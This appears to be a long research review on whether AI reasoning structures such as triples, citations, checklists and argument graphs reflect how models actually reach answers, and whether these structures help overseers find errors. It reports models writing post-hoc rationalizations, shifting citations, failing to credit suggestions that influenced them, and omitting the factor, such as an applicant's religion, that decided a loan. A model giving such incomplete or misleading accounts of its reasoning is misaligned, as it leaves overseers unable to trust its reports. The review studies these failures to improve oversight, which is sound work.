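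Checking the output can't reveal that a program merely copied its answer from the earlier reasoning if that answer is correct. All 26 copying programs passed when the earlier answer was right, and all 19 failed when it was wrong. Of the 84 programs that did their own search after a wrong answer, 32% found a correct solution, and another 37 printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning. The same misreading of the problem may have affected both the reasoning and the program, or the language model that classified the programs may have missed subtler copying.

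Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, places, days and times in scheduling and visit-planning problems with placeholders, and the program received the real values only when it ran. This reduced the text that models wrote to solve the problem in advance by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. Telling the models not to solve it in advance had much less effect.

For the clips problem, this would mean asking the model about N friends and having the program supply the 48. The model wouldn't know that the answer was 72, so it couldn't write a graph to fit that answer. It could still get the relationships wrong, for instance by doubling N for May instead of halving it.

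### Which tasks have an executor

An executor needs a fixed rule that turns the structure into an answer, and a notation that can express the problem. Arithmetic, timetables, logic puzzles, database queries and many planning problems meet both conditions. Somov and colleagues chose their four tasks because each had such a rule.

A notation may be unable to express part of a problem, even in a field that suits it. Amonkar and colleagues mention block-stacking problems with numerical limits that their planning language can't express. The model has to work out what those limits imply before it writes the program, so the executor never checks that reasoning.

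Law is harder still. The translations in *Know Your Limits* included assumptions that weren't in the source text, such as survival obligations (duties that continue after a contract ends). No fixed rule can decide whether a summary is fair or an apology is sincere, and Senatorov and colleagues accept that their method may not suit open-ended or qualitative reasoning.

Many tasks require judgement before a last step that follows a rule. A program can follow the Varga triples from Szeged to Hungary, but the model first has to read the passage and write the triples. A program can also add up the marks on a chemistry rubric without error, but the model decides whether the student explained why an electron is hard to remove. An overseer who doubts the grade has to check that decision against the student's answer.

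## Can a structure be written to fit an answer already chosen?

A committed structure appears before the answer, but the model may have settled on the answer before writing either. It could do so while reading a question as short as the one about Varga, or during hidden thinking before the visible structure begins. Some systems even have the model reason in prose first and fill in the required format afterwards.

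### Two sets of true triples

Suppose the Varga passage had two more sentences:

5. A company brochure from 1962 gives Varga's birthplace as Linz, in Austria.
6. Marlow Instruments withdrew the brochure a year later because the birthplace was wrong.

A model could then write either of these sets:

| Complete set | Trimmed set |
|---|---|
| (Ilse Varga, born in, Szeged) | |
| (Szeged, located in, Hungary) | |
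| (1962 brochure, gives Varga's birthplace as, Linz) | (1962 brochure, gives Varga's birthplace as, Linz) |
| (Linz, located in, Austria) | (Linz, located in, Austria) |
| (Marlow Instruments, withdrew, 1962 brochure) | |
| Answer: Hungary | Answer: Austria |

Both triples in the trimmed set match the passage, and they form an unbroken path to Austria. A program that checked each triple separately would accept both. Only a reader who compares the set with the passage will notice what was left out.

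The trimmed set could have come about in two ways. The model might have taken its answer from the brochure and missed the correction, in which case the triples record what it used. Or it might have settled on Austria because the head office is in Vienna, then picked the brochure because it supported that answer. The text would be the same in both cases, but in the second the triples would be a post-hoc structure, and deleting the brochure triple might not change the answer.

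### When does a model settle on its answer?

Researchers look for answers that form before the written reasoning by using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five small models just before they began to reason in prose about two-answer questions. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sport. On logic questions, where written reasoning generally helped the models most, they scored only 0.69 to 0.88.

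To test whether these patterns affected the answer, Cox and colleagues added them to the model's activity as it wrote, pushing it towards the wrong answer. This flipped more answers than random patterns of the same size did. The model sometimes made up a fact to fit the wrong answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes gave true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In a set of triples, an overseer could catch the made-up fact by checking a source and the faulty conclusion by checking the logic. The trimmed Varga set could pass both checks, and Cox and colleagues' scheme for classifying reasoning has no category for true facts chosen selectively.

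The push lasted for the whole response, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model's state before writing had fixed the answer. In a reasoning model, the same method flipped few answers. But *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found early decisions in reasoning models too. Probes could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing against the decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the reversal.

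With harder calculations, a probe usually cannot read the final answer before the written reasoning begins. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) repeated an earlier arithmetic experiment and found a success rate of 32% at that point. In the earlier experiment, the rate was 18% before the reasoning and 95% to 100% during it. Post-hoc structures are therefore a greater risk when the question is easy enough for the model to answer without working through it.

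Researchers can also mistake a probe's detection of the next word for evidence of a decision. In one experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. If a probe detects "Hungary" just before the model writes (Szeged, located in, Hungary), it may only be detecting the end of that triple. A probe applied before the first triple is less open to this objection.

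### Citations as a test case

A citation is a very small evidence structure that links a statement to a source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document containing that answer. The citation is correct, but the model may have already had the answer and cited the document because it matched. They call this post-rationalization.

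To look for this, they planted text. They used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from sources. For each question, it received five documents and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the question again. Among reruns that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document:

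- 57% of the time if the document was relevant but previously uncited.
- 55% of the time if the answer had cited it for something else.
- 12% of the time if it was a random document.

Command R+ predicts which documents to cite before it writes its answer, but a stray phrase could still change its citations.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026) and added a control. Their baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they told to answer from five passages and end each sentence with one citation. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer into a retrieved passage that the sentence hadn't cited. Then they ran the question again, found the closest matching sentence in the new answer, and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

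In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still there.

As a control, Khan and Bhuyan reran the question without the planted words. In the main version of the test, this restores the original input, and the settings made the model's output repeatable, so the control rate is zero. The control matters more for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. Counting any citation, the model cited these passages in 79% to 90% of cases after planting, compared with 100% in the control. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

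They also tested three search agents trained from the same baseline with rewards for correct answers. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to a relevant passage that it hadn't cited before:

| Model | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (baseline) | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
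| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

The search-trained models did no better than the baseline. The only statistically clear difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it may have missed a small improvement. It also gave the models fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had been trained to do.

Khan and Bhuyan describe the moved citations as unfaithful, but the rates don't show what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful. In the Joker example, the model may have used the article about Ledger the first time. A citation that stays in place can also be post-hoc, because a model answering from memory may keep choosing the source that fits best. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may reasonably cite one that now contains its words. The test does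 show that a few copied words can move a citation without changing the answer.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for what causes it to cite a document. They swapped internal activity between runs in which the document answered the question and runs in which it was about something else. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the parts of the model that promoted citing produced more than 90% of the missing citations, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers.

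This is good evidence that citing and answering are partly separate processes. The evidence that the model relies on matching names is weaker, because the irrelevant documents were also about different subjects. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would have better tested whether the model checks more than the name.

### Asking the model what it used

An overseer could ask the model which evidence mattered. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested this on 200 contested yes-or-no questions, each with about nine documents. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the probability of "yes". The model named the document with the largest effect on 26% of questions.

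Guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so the model did better than chance. The score may also understate what it could report. Adding the whole set of documents moved this model's probability of "yes" by less than one percentage point on average, so the most influential document may often have been only trivially more influential than the others.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) set a clearer test. They gave a model a question with a suggested answer from the user, then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it, or never adopted it. Each response had to end with a line naming the information the answer relied on, or "none".

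Nine of eleven frontier models credited suggestions that influenced their answers only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. In both cases, an overseer would learn little about which suggestions had influenced the answer.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own responses, changing only the last line to match the result of the removal test. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited none of the suggestions that had influenced its answers. Afterwards it credited 86% of them, but it also wrongly credited 14% of the suggestions that hadn't mattered, up from 1%. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of case rose from 0.49, about chance, to 0.86. For answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the user most needs to know whether the model reached the answer independently, it rose from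 0.49 to 0.77.

The skill transferred unevenly across kinds of information. When Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions, its score on answers influenced by software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information improved results on all four and on some others, but barely helped with notes in the system prompt. When two sources conflicted and the influential one was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases.

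Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning didn't carry over to the last line. The model scored 0.74 in its reasoning and 0.50 in what the user saw. An overseer who reads only the committed structure could therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its hidden reasoning.

### The missing reason

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show how a model's reasoning can state true facts but omit the factor that decided the answer. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, changing one detail at a time. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, without citing religion in either case. It called the debt-to-income ratio too great a concern in the rejection, but said in the approval that creditworthiness outweighed the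 same ratio.

Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion reversed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion 12.4% of the time. Some of those reversals may have been due to chance, in which case the model was right not to mention religion. But chance can't readily explain the overall difference in approval rates.

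These models reasoned in prose, but a checklist could also leave out the influence of religion. The model might enter the correct income, debt and credit history for both applicants, then answer "yes" to "Is the debt acceptable?" for one and "no" for the other. Someone comparing the two checklists would see where the decisions diverged. An overseer with a single application has nothing to compare it with, so "no" looks like an ordinary judgement. Adding a question about religion would help only if she already suspected that it had affected the decision.

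*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues against treating every such omission as unfaithfulness. Any short account of a model's computation leaves things out, and in some models more than half of the reasoning that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair defence of what the model did write, which may have contributed to the answer, but the rejected applicant's file still lacks the reason for the decision.

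### When a label carries extra information

A concept bottleneck model scores an input on concepts that people have named, then predicts the answer from those scores. To identify a bird, it might score "red wings" and "long beak" before it predicts the species. The model is supposed to use only these scores to predict the answer, much as a program uses only the triples when it computes an answer from them.

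But a score can carry more than its label implies. If the model gives "red wings" 0.83 for one species and 0.87 for another, the second stage can tell the species apart even though both have red wings. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Cᵢ is the true concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, Y is the answer, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a more practical measure, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. It warns that correcting a concept by hand can then make the answer worse, because the correction also wipes out the hidden information.

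*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures and retrain the model. If the model's answers depended only on what the labels mean, it should do no better than chance. A model restricted to yes-or-no concepts did fall to about chance, but one that used continuous scores stayed almost as accurate as before.

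A low leakage score is not enough, though, because a model can avoid leakage by bypassing its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the least leakage predicted its answer from the picture rather than the concepts.

The parallel with written structures is closest when a separate program or model receives only the structure. A free-text field gives the writer more room to include the answer than a yes-or-no item does. For example, a field for Varga's birthplace could contain "Szeged, so the answer is Hungary", which states the answer as well as the fact. Restricting the fields limits this, but a model can still mark rubric items true or false to reach a grade it has already chosen. When one model writes both the structure and the answer, it can usually still see the question, so it doesn't need to pass information covertly through the structure.

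Leakage in text is also harder to define. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) counts an explanation as leaking if a second model can predict the first model's answer from the explanation alone. It measures how much explanations help the second model predict the answer, separately for leaking and non-leaking ones, and averages the two results. This stops a model from scoring well just by restating its answer. But the paper notes that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. A complete set of triples has to leak, because it contains everything needed to infer the answer. Anyone can infer "Hungary" from the two original Varga triples, whether the model used them to reach its answer or chose them afterwards.

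### Telling a post-hoc structure from a used one

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the finished structure | Whether the answer follows the change | A model that chose its answer first but still follows edits |
| Remove a source or detail from the input | Whether it affected the answer | Two sources that each suffice, so that removing either changes nothing |
| Plant words in another source | Whether a citation follows wording | A stable citation to a source the model didn't need |
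| Probe the model before it writes | Whether an answer is already readable | Whether the model goes on to use the structure |
| Suggest an answer and compare structures | Whether the chosen evidence changes to fit | An early answer that no suggestion prompted |

Cox and colleagues' results show why the edit test alone can't establish whether a model chose its answer before writing its reasoning. On the anachronism questions, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers, so the models mostly didn't need it. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. A model can therefore change its answer to follow altered reasoning even when it could have answered without any.

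Probes have shown some promise in detecting when a hint prompted the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open models multiple-choice questions with hints and looked for cases where the hint had changed the answer. Probes applied before the model began reasoning detected these cases about as well as a GPT-5 nano monitor that read the full reasoning. The comparison put the monitor at a disadvantage, because the researchers had filtered out reasoning that mentioned the hint. Probes require access to the model's internal activity, which most outside overseers lack.

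An overseer can suggest an answer to the model without such access. For the Varga question, the overseer could run the model several times with the passage alone and several times with an added remark from a user that Varga was surely Austrian. If the model usually produced the complete set of triples without the remark and the trimmed set with it, the remark would have changed which evidence the model selected. The loan experiment applied the same logic to prose.

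An overseer can also try to prevent fitting by withholding information the model would need to identify the answer. Amonkar and colleagues did this for scheduling problems by replacing names and times with placeholders. On the Varga passage, hiding only the countries wouldn't work, since the model could infer them from the cities, Szeged and Linz. The overseer would have to hide the cities and the surname too, and still tell the model which placeholder stood for the birthplace and which for the head office.

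## Do structures help people and automated checkers find errors?

Even a structure written to fit an answer could help an overseer if it made mistakes easier to spot. In user studies, graphs helped people find errors in school arithmetic and hard word puzzles, but made them worse at judging explanations of visual puzzles. Automated checkers that work from graphs usually catch more errors than those that read the whole text, but they also reject more sound steps. In nearly all of these studies, the graph came from a finished solution or a known answer, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a model has to commit to a structure first.

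### Checking school arithmetic

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 university students to check worked solutions to school word problems. Each student used one of four formats. The plain format was step-by-step text. The interactive text format showed one step at a time beside a summary of the problem, and gave each quantity a fixed colour. The other two formats kept the summary and the colours, but one presented the steps as simple code and the other as a graph in which operations link the quantities.

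Each student judged ten solutions, nine with a planted error and one without. If they thought a solution was wrong, they had to name the faulty step.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

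All three interactive formats led to significantly higher accuracy than plain text on both measures. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the interactive formats, and time did not differ significantly between any two formats.

The graph beat plain text by 12.1 points in correct verdicts and by 19.1 points in finding the faulty step. Interactive text, which has no graph, beat plain text by 7.1 and 13.2 points on the same measures. Much of the graph's benefit therefore probably came from features that a designer could add to ordinary prose, such as the summary and the colours.

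The verdict scores are hard to interpret because nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. The scores for finding the faulty step are more informative, because each solution had four to seven steps and students were unlikely to find the error by guessing. With only one sound solution per student, the study provides little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix to cover nine kinds of error without tiring the students. They report the same test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake, though their follow-up comparisons of individual formats differ.

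The students could also have solved these problems themselves, and someone who can work out half of 48 will notice a wrong value in any format. An overseer of a capable model may not be able to solve the problems the model is working on.

### Verbal and visual puzzles

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 204 people recruited online. Their graphs are argument maps, with nodes for premises and conclusions and edges for support or objection. Most nodes display a short triple (for example, that a person was walking toward the Statue of Liberty from 5am to 6am), and hovering over the node shows the full sentence. A comparison group read the same content as text with headings and bullet points.

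Each participant worked on either verbal or visual puzzles. In a verbal puzzle, they might have to work out when someone could have gone to the park, given a list of what that person did that day. The visual puzzles showed a grid of shapes with one missing. Participants gave an answer, read an AI-written explanation, and then gave a final answer. For 5 of the 15 questions, the explanation supported a wrong answer.

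The table shows how results with the graph differed from results with text, in percentage points:

| What participants did | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong explanation | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Rejected a wrong explanation and chose the correct answer | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a correct explanation | about +3 | +18.6 |

The two approximate figures follow from the coefficients of Wang and colleagues' statistical model. The researchers do not list either figure among their significant results.

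On verbal puzzles, the graph helped only with hard questions, where people followed wrong explanations 19.9 points less often and corrected them 18.2 points more often. Across correct and wrong explanations together, the share that people rightly accepted or rejected on hard questions rose by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The benefit also depended on how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, which Wang and colleagues measured. On verbal puzzles, high scorers followed wrong explanations 19.5 points less often with the graph, while the rest showed no reliable difference. Across both kinds of puzzle, high scorers were also more likely to reject correct explanations when they had a graph, so part of the effect may be that they became more suspicious of explanations in general.

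People preferred the format that helped them less, so a developer who relied on user preference would have chosen the wrong format for both kinds of puzzle. On verbal puzzles, where the graph helped more, people rated it 0.76 points lower than text for satisfaction and found it more demanding. On visual puzzles, where text helped more, they rated the graph 0.74 points higher for satisfaction and 0.99 points higher for engagement.

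Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph suits verbal puzzles because each node is an inference the reader can check against the question. In a visual puzzle the evidence is in the picture, so a reader checking a node that describes how a shape changes from one square to the next must still look back at the grid, while also keeping the graph in mind. Participants' comments fit this account, and many asked for highlights on the picture itself.

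### Can a tidy graph make bad reasoning more convincing?

Wang and colleagues conclude that this happened on the visual puzzles. People found the graph more helpful than text and spent less time on each question (28.2 seconds versus 36.7), but they corrected fewer errors.

The graph may instead have confused people, which would explain the figures at least as well. If it had simply made every explanation more convincing, people would have accepted more of the correct ones, but they rejected more of them. When the explanation was wrong, the share of people who found the correct answer fell by 23 points, while the share who followed the explanation rose by only about 11. The rest of the drop must come from people who rejected the explanation and chose a different wrong answer.

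The graph exposed bad reasoning on verbal puzzles. Some participants said that seeing a mistake made them distrust the AI's later explanations. A graph seems most likely to make bad reasoning look sound when readers can't easily check its nodes.

These results depend on how the researchers produced the bad reasoning. They gave GPT-5.4 a question and an answer, and the model wrote an argument map for that answer. For the wrong explanations, they picked a wrong answer at random. The graphs were therefore post-hoc structures by design, and two coders checked 180 of them for flaws. Only five had structural faults, all of them too many edges. Among the 60 graphs that argued for a wrong answer, the coders recorded these problems:

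- 30 cases of a conclusion that didn't follow from the evidence.
- 26 cases of false or invented evidence.
- 10 cases of a missing constraint that mattered to the answer.

The 120 graphs for correct answers had almost none of these problems, although 10 contained claims about fine visual details that the coders couldn't confirm from the picture.

A careful reader could therefore catch most of the bad graphs. But a logic puzzle has one provable answer, so an argument for any other answer nearly always needs a false step. When evidence conflicts, an argument can mislead just by leaving some of it out. The trimmed set of Varga triples supported the answer "Austria" with the withdrawn brochure, yet it contained no false triple and no broken link. Neither user study separately reports how well people notice such omissions.

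### Display is not commitment

Both studies compare ways of displaying the same content. Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the parts of each finished solution and then turned the labelled version into all four formats. Wang and colleagues derived their text and their graphs from the same argument maps. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of layout, but it can't show whether a model that has to write a graph first makes fewer errors or makes errors that are easier to see.

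Readers in the text group also saw unusually tidy text, an organised summary of an argument. Raw free chain-of-thought is often much longer and includes abandoned ideas. Compared with that kind of text, a graph might have a larger advantage, or it might become unreadable.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) tried graphs on longer reasoning. Their tool, ReasonDiag, marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs from each one to the later steps that depend on it. Sixteen people used it to examine two flawed traces, one with 97 steps and the other about a baseball player's statistics. In the baseball trace, one participant followed the links and saw that the model had expressed doubt about a figure when first recalling it, but later treated it as settled without finding new evidence.

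Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. Nobody did the same task with plain text, so the ratings don't show that the tool helped them find more errors. Some participants struggled with the density of the links, and one complained that once many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps they connected.

### Linking each step to its premises

Graphs can also help software check reasoning. A developer can let one model reason freely and have a second model extract the graph afterwards, so the first model doesn't have to work differently.

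Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, extract one kind of link, from each step to the earlier steps it relies on. Suppose a model writes this solution to the problem about Natalia's clips:

1. Natalia sold 48 clips in April.
2. She sold half as many in May, which is 48 ÷ 2 = 26.
3. In total she sold 48 + 26 = 74.

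The method has four stages:

1. **Find the premises.** For each step, a model reads the question and all the earlier steps, then lists the ones that the step uses directly. Step 2 relies on step 1, and step 3 relies on both.
2. **Check the calculation.** A model looks at each step alone and decides whether its mathematics is right. It should reject step 2, because half of 48 is 24.
3. **Check the logic.** A model sees a step with its premises and nothing else, and decides whether the step is consistent with them.
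4. **Follow the links.** A program looks for sound steps that rely on faulty ones. Step 3 adds its two numbers correctly, but one of them is wrong, so the program labels step 3 an accumulation error.

The premises should be the smallest set of earlier steps that lets a checker verify the new one. Write F(s | P) = 1 if a checker can verify step s from the set P, and 0 if it can't. Then P is the premise set of s if

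F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P

Mukherjee and colleagues care more about finding every premise (recall) than about avoiding unnecessary ones (precision), because a missing premise can make a sound step look unjustified, while an unnecessary one gives the checker a little more to read. GPT-4o had 94% recall and 86% precision on school problems, and 90% recall and 69% precision on competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B found 82% of the premises on competition problems, but about half of the premises it listed were wrong.

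To test the full method, they collected solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B and had OpenAI's o1-preview label the premises and errors. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels. The table covers solutions to school problems that ended in a wrong answer. It shows how often each checker labelled a step correctly, either with the full text in one prompt or with the four-stage method:

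| Checker | Sound steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, full text | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, full text | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

These models date from 2024, so the comparison matters more than the absolute scores. The largest improvement is in accumulation errors, which a program labels by following links. An overseer usually cares more about the original mistakes, where the gain was 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o. The extracted links may not explain all of the improvement, because the full-text checker had to choose among all the labels in one prompt, while the four-stage method asked about mathematics and logic separately.

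The checkers also marked correct work as wrong more often. On competition problems that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% with the full text to 91.8% with premises, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 96.2% to 77.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B as the checker, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, which made the method worse overall on that dataset.

Mistakes in extracting premises seem to have had little effect on the larger models' accuracy. When Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the extracted premises with the reference ones, the average accuracy of three large models rose by at most 3.5 points and sometimes fell slightly.

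They also found that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. On school problems, GPT-4o with premises classified 86.7% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors, but only 65.2% in solutions with natural errors. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study saw only planted errors, so their scores may also be too high.

### When one bad flag spreads

ReasonDiag flags suspected errors with a longer version of this process. A model extracts the premises of each checkable sentence. The tool then compares factual claims with web search results and translates inferences into formal logic so that a solver can test them.

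Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag on 13 long traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences that human annotators had labelled. ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, compared with 66% for a simple prompt that asked GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong. But only 31% of the sentences ReasonDiag flagged were errors, compared with 43% for the simple prompt. The simple prompt also had a higher F1 score, 0.470 against 0.386.

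Chen and colleagues accept more false alarms because a missed error can mislead the user or force a search through the whole trace. Their system can raise false alarms because it flags a factual claim if web sources conflict or it finds no sources, and because its solver rejects any inference that relies on an unstated assumption, however ordinary.

About 44% of the false alarms came through the links, on steps that the tool flagged only because they depended on an earlier flagged step. In one trace, the model correctly wrote that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers. The search returned a similar but different claim, and the tool treated it as a refutation and flagged 18 steps in a row.

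The same links make such a mistake easier to undo. A reader can trace the 18 flags back to one claim, check that claim, and dismiss the flags together. A plain list of flagged sentences would not show that the flags had a common cause.

### Tracing support back to the question

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to check whether every claim has a complete chain of support. A language model first judges whether sets of earlier statements entail a later one, make it plausible, contradict it, or have no clear bearing on it. A program then removes weak and redundant links and works backwards from each statement. It marks a statement as supported if at least one set of premises supports it and every premise in that set is itself supported, all the way back to the question and its context.

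Suppose a model answers the Varga question by writing that she was born in Szeged, that Szeged is in Hungary, and that she was therefore born in Hungary. If the passage supports the first two statements, the conclusion passes. If the passage doesn't mention where Szeged is, the second statement is an "orphan", meaning it has no usable support. The conclusion then fails too, even though it follows from the first two statements.

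They tested this on 100 solutions to olympiad mathematics problems and on 40 real cases in children's urology. In the clinical cases, a small Qwen model recommended the next step and explained why, and two doctors labelled its statements. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of sound statements that passed, then the percentage of flawed ones that passed. "Direct" means that the model judged each statement itself, and "graph" means that it only labelled the links:

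| Model | Maths, direct | Maths, graph | Clinical, direct | Clinical, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.4 / 47.0 | 52.9 / 21.2 | 95.0 / 79.3 | 52.5 / 35.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.3 / 46.5 | 56.9 / 23.7 | 97.5 / 89.7 | 56.3 / 41.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 97.4 / 63.5 | 63.3 / 27.5 | 98.8 / 77.2 | 51.9 / 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97.0 / 69.4 | 48.4 / 21.0 | 95.6 / 95.9 | 59.4 / 49.0 |

The direct judges approved most of the flawed clinical statements. With the graph, far fewer flawed statements passed, but far fewer sound ones passed too. Kohli and colleagues combine the share of sound statements passed and the share of flawed ones rejected into a single score. On the clinical cases, this score rose from 0.08–0.37 to 0.55–0.58 with the graph. Tossing a coin for each statement would score about 0.5.

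A good checker passes many more sound statements than flawed ones, so the difference between those two pass rates is a better guide to its judgement. For GPT-OSS-120B on the clinical cases, the difference was 16 points when it judged directly and 17 with the graph. For Gemma 4, it fell from 22 points to 13 with the graph. The graph helped Qwen3-30B, whose direct judgements had been useless. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly, passed 90.0% of sound clinical statements and 59.3% of flawed ones, a difference of 31 points. The graph mostly made the checkers stricter, without making them consistently better at telling sound statements from flawed ones.

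In the clinical cases, the audit marked 38% to 46% of statements as orphans. Some of these were probably general medical facts that didn't appear in the case notes. The audit also doesn't check facts, so if an explanation starts from a false claim that the graph accepts, everything that follows from that claim can pass too.

### Dividing the work among auditors

When software splits reasoning into parts, different checkers can examine different parts. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) breaks finished reasoning into five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations. Ordinary programs, language models and people each check the parts they are suited to, and the system combines their votes. Each checker sees only a fragment, so a company could have its model's reasoning audited without revealing all of it.

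On 200 questions with labelled reasoning, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, a majority vote of language models 68.7%, and the best single model 67.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because TRUST also changed how the checking and voting worked.

Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a small trial with 15 doctoral students and 10 school mathematics problems. TRUST had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people working without it and 0.40 for versions that cut the reasoning at random or at fixed lengths. Ten problems are too few to give much confidence in these figures. In another test, of auditors' bias towards their own reasoning, TRUST's accuracy was only 34.1%. GPT-OSS-20B alone reached 60.9%, although it was strongly biased towards its own reasoning.

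The decomposition is also slow. Huang and colleagues put each of its five stages at 30 to 90 seconds with a general-purpose model, so an auditor might wait several minutes before starting to check.

### Comparing the graph with what the model depends on

An extracted graph records which steps appear to support which. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare these apparent links with the model's own behaviour. For each step A, their graph contains a set σ(A), a smallest group of earlier steps from which A follows, given the question q. They then measure how much the remaining earlier steps, R, add to the model's prediction of A:

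I(A; R | q, σ(A))

Here I is the information that R gives about A when q and σ(A) are known. If it is zero, the model's prediction of the step depends only on what the text presents as the step's basis. A high value means other parts of the text also affected the prediction. Liu and colleagues add up this extra dependence over all the steps and the answer, then divide the sum by the model's total dependence on earlier steps to get an unfaithfulness score.

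The score responded as intended when researchers introduced hidden dependence, but it was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct. It might therefore work as a test of faithfulness, but it is a poor way to detect errors.

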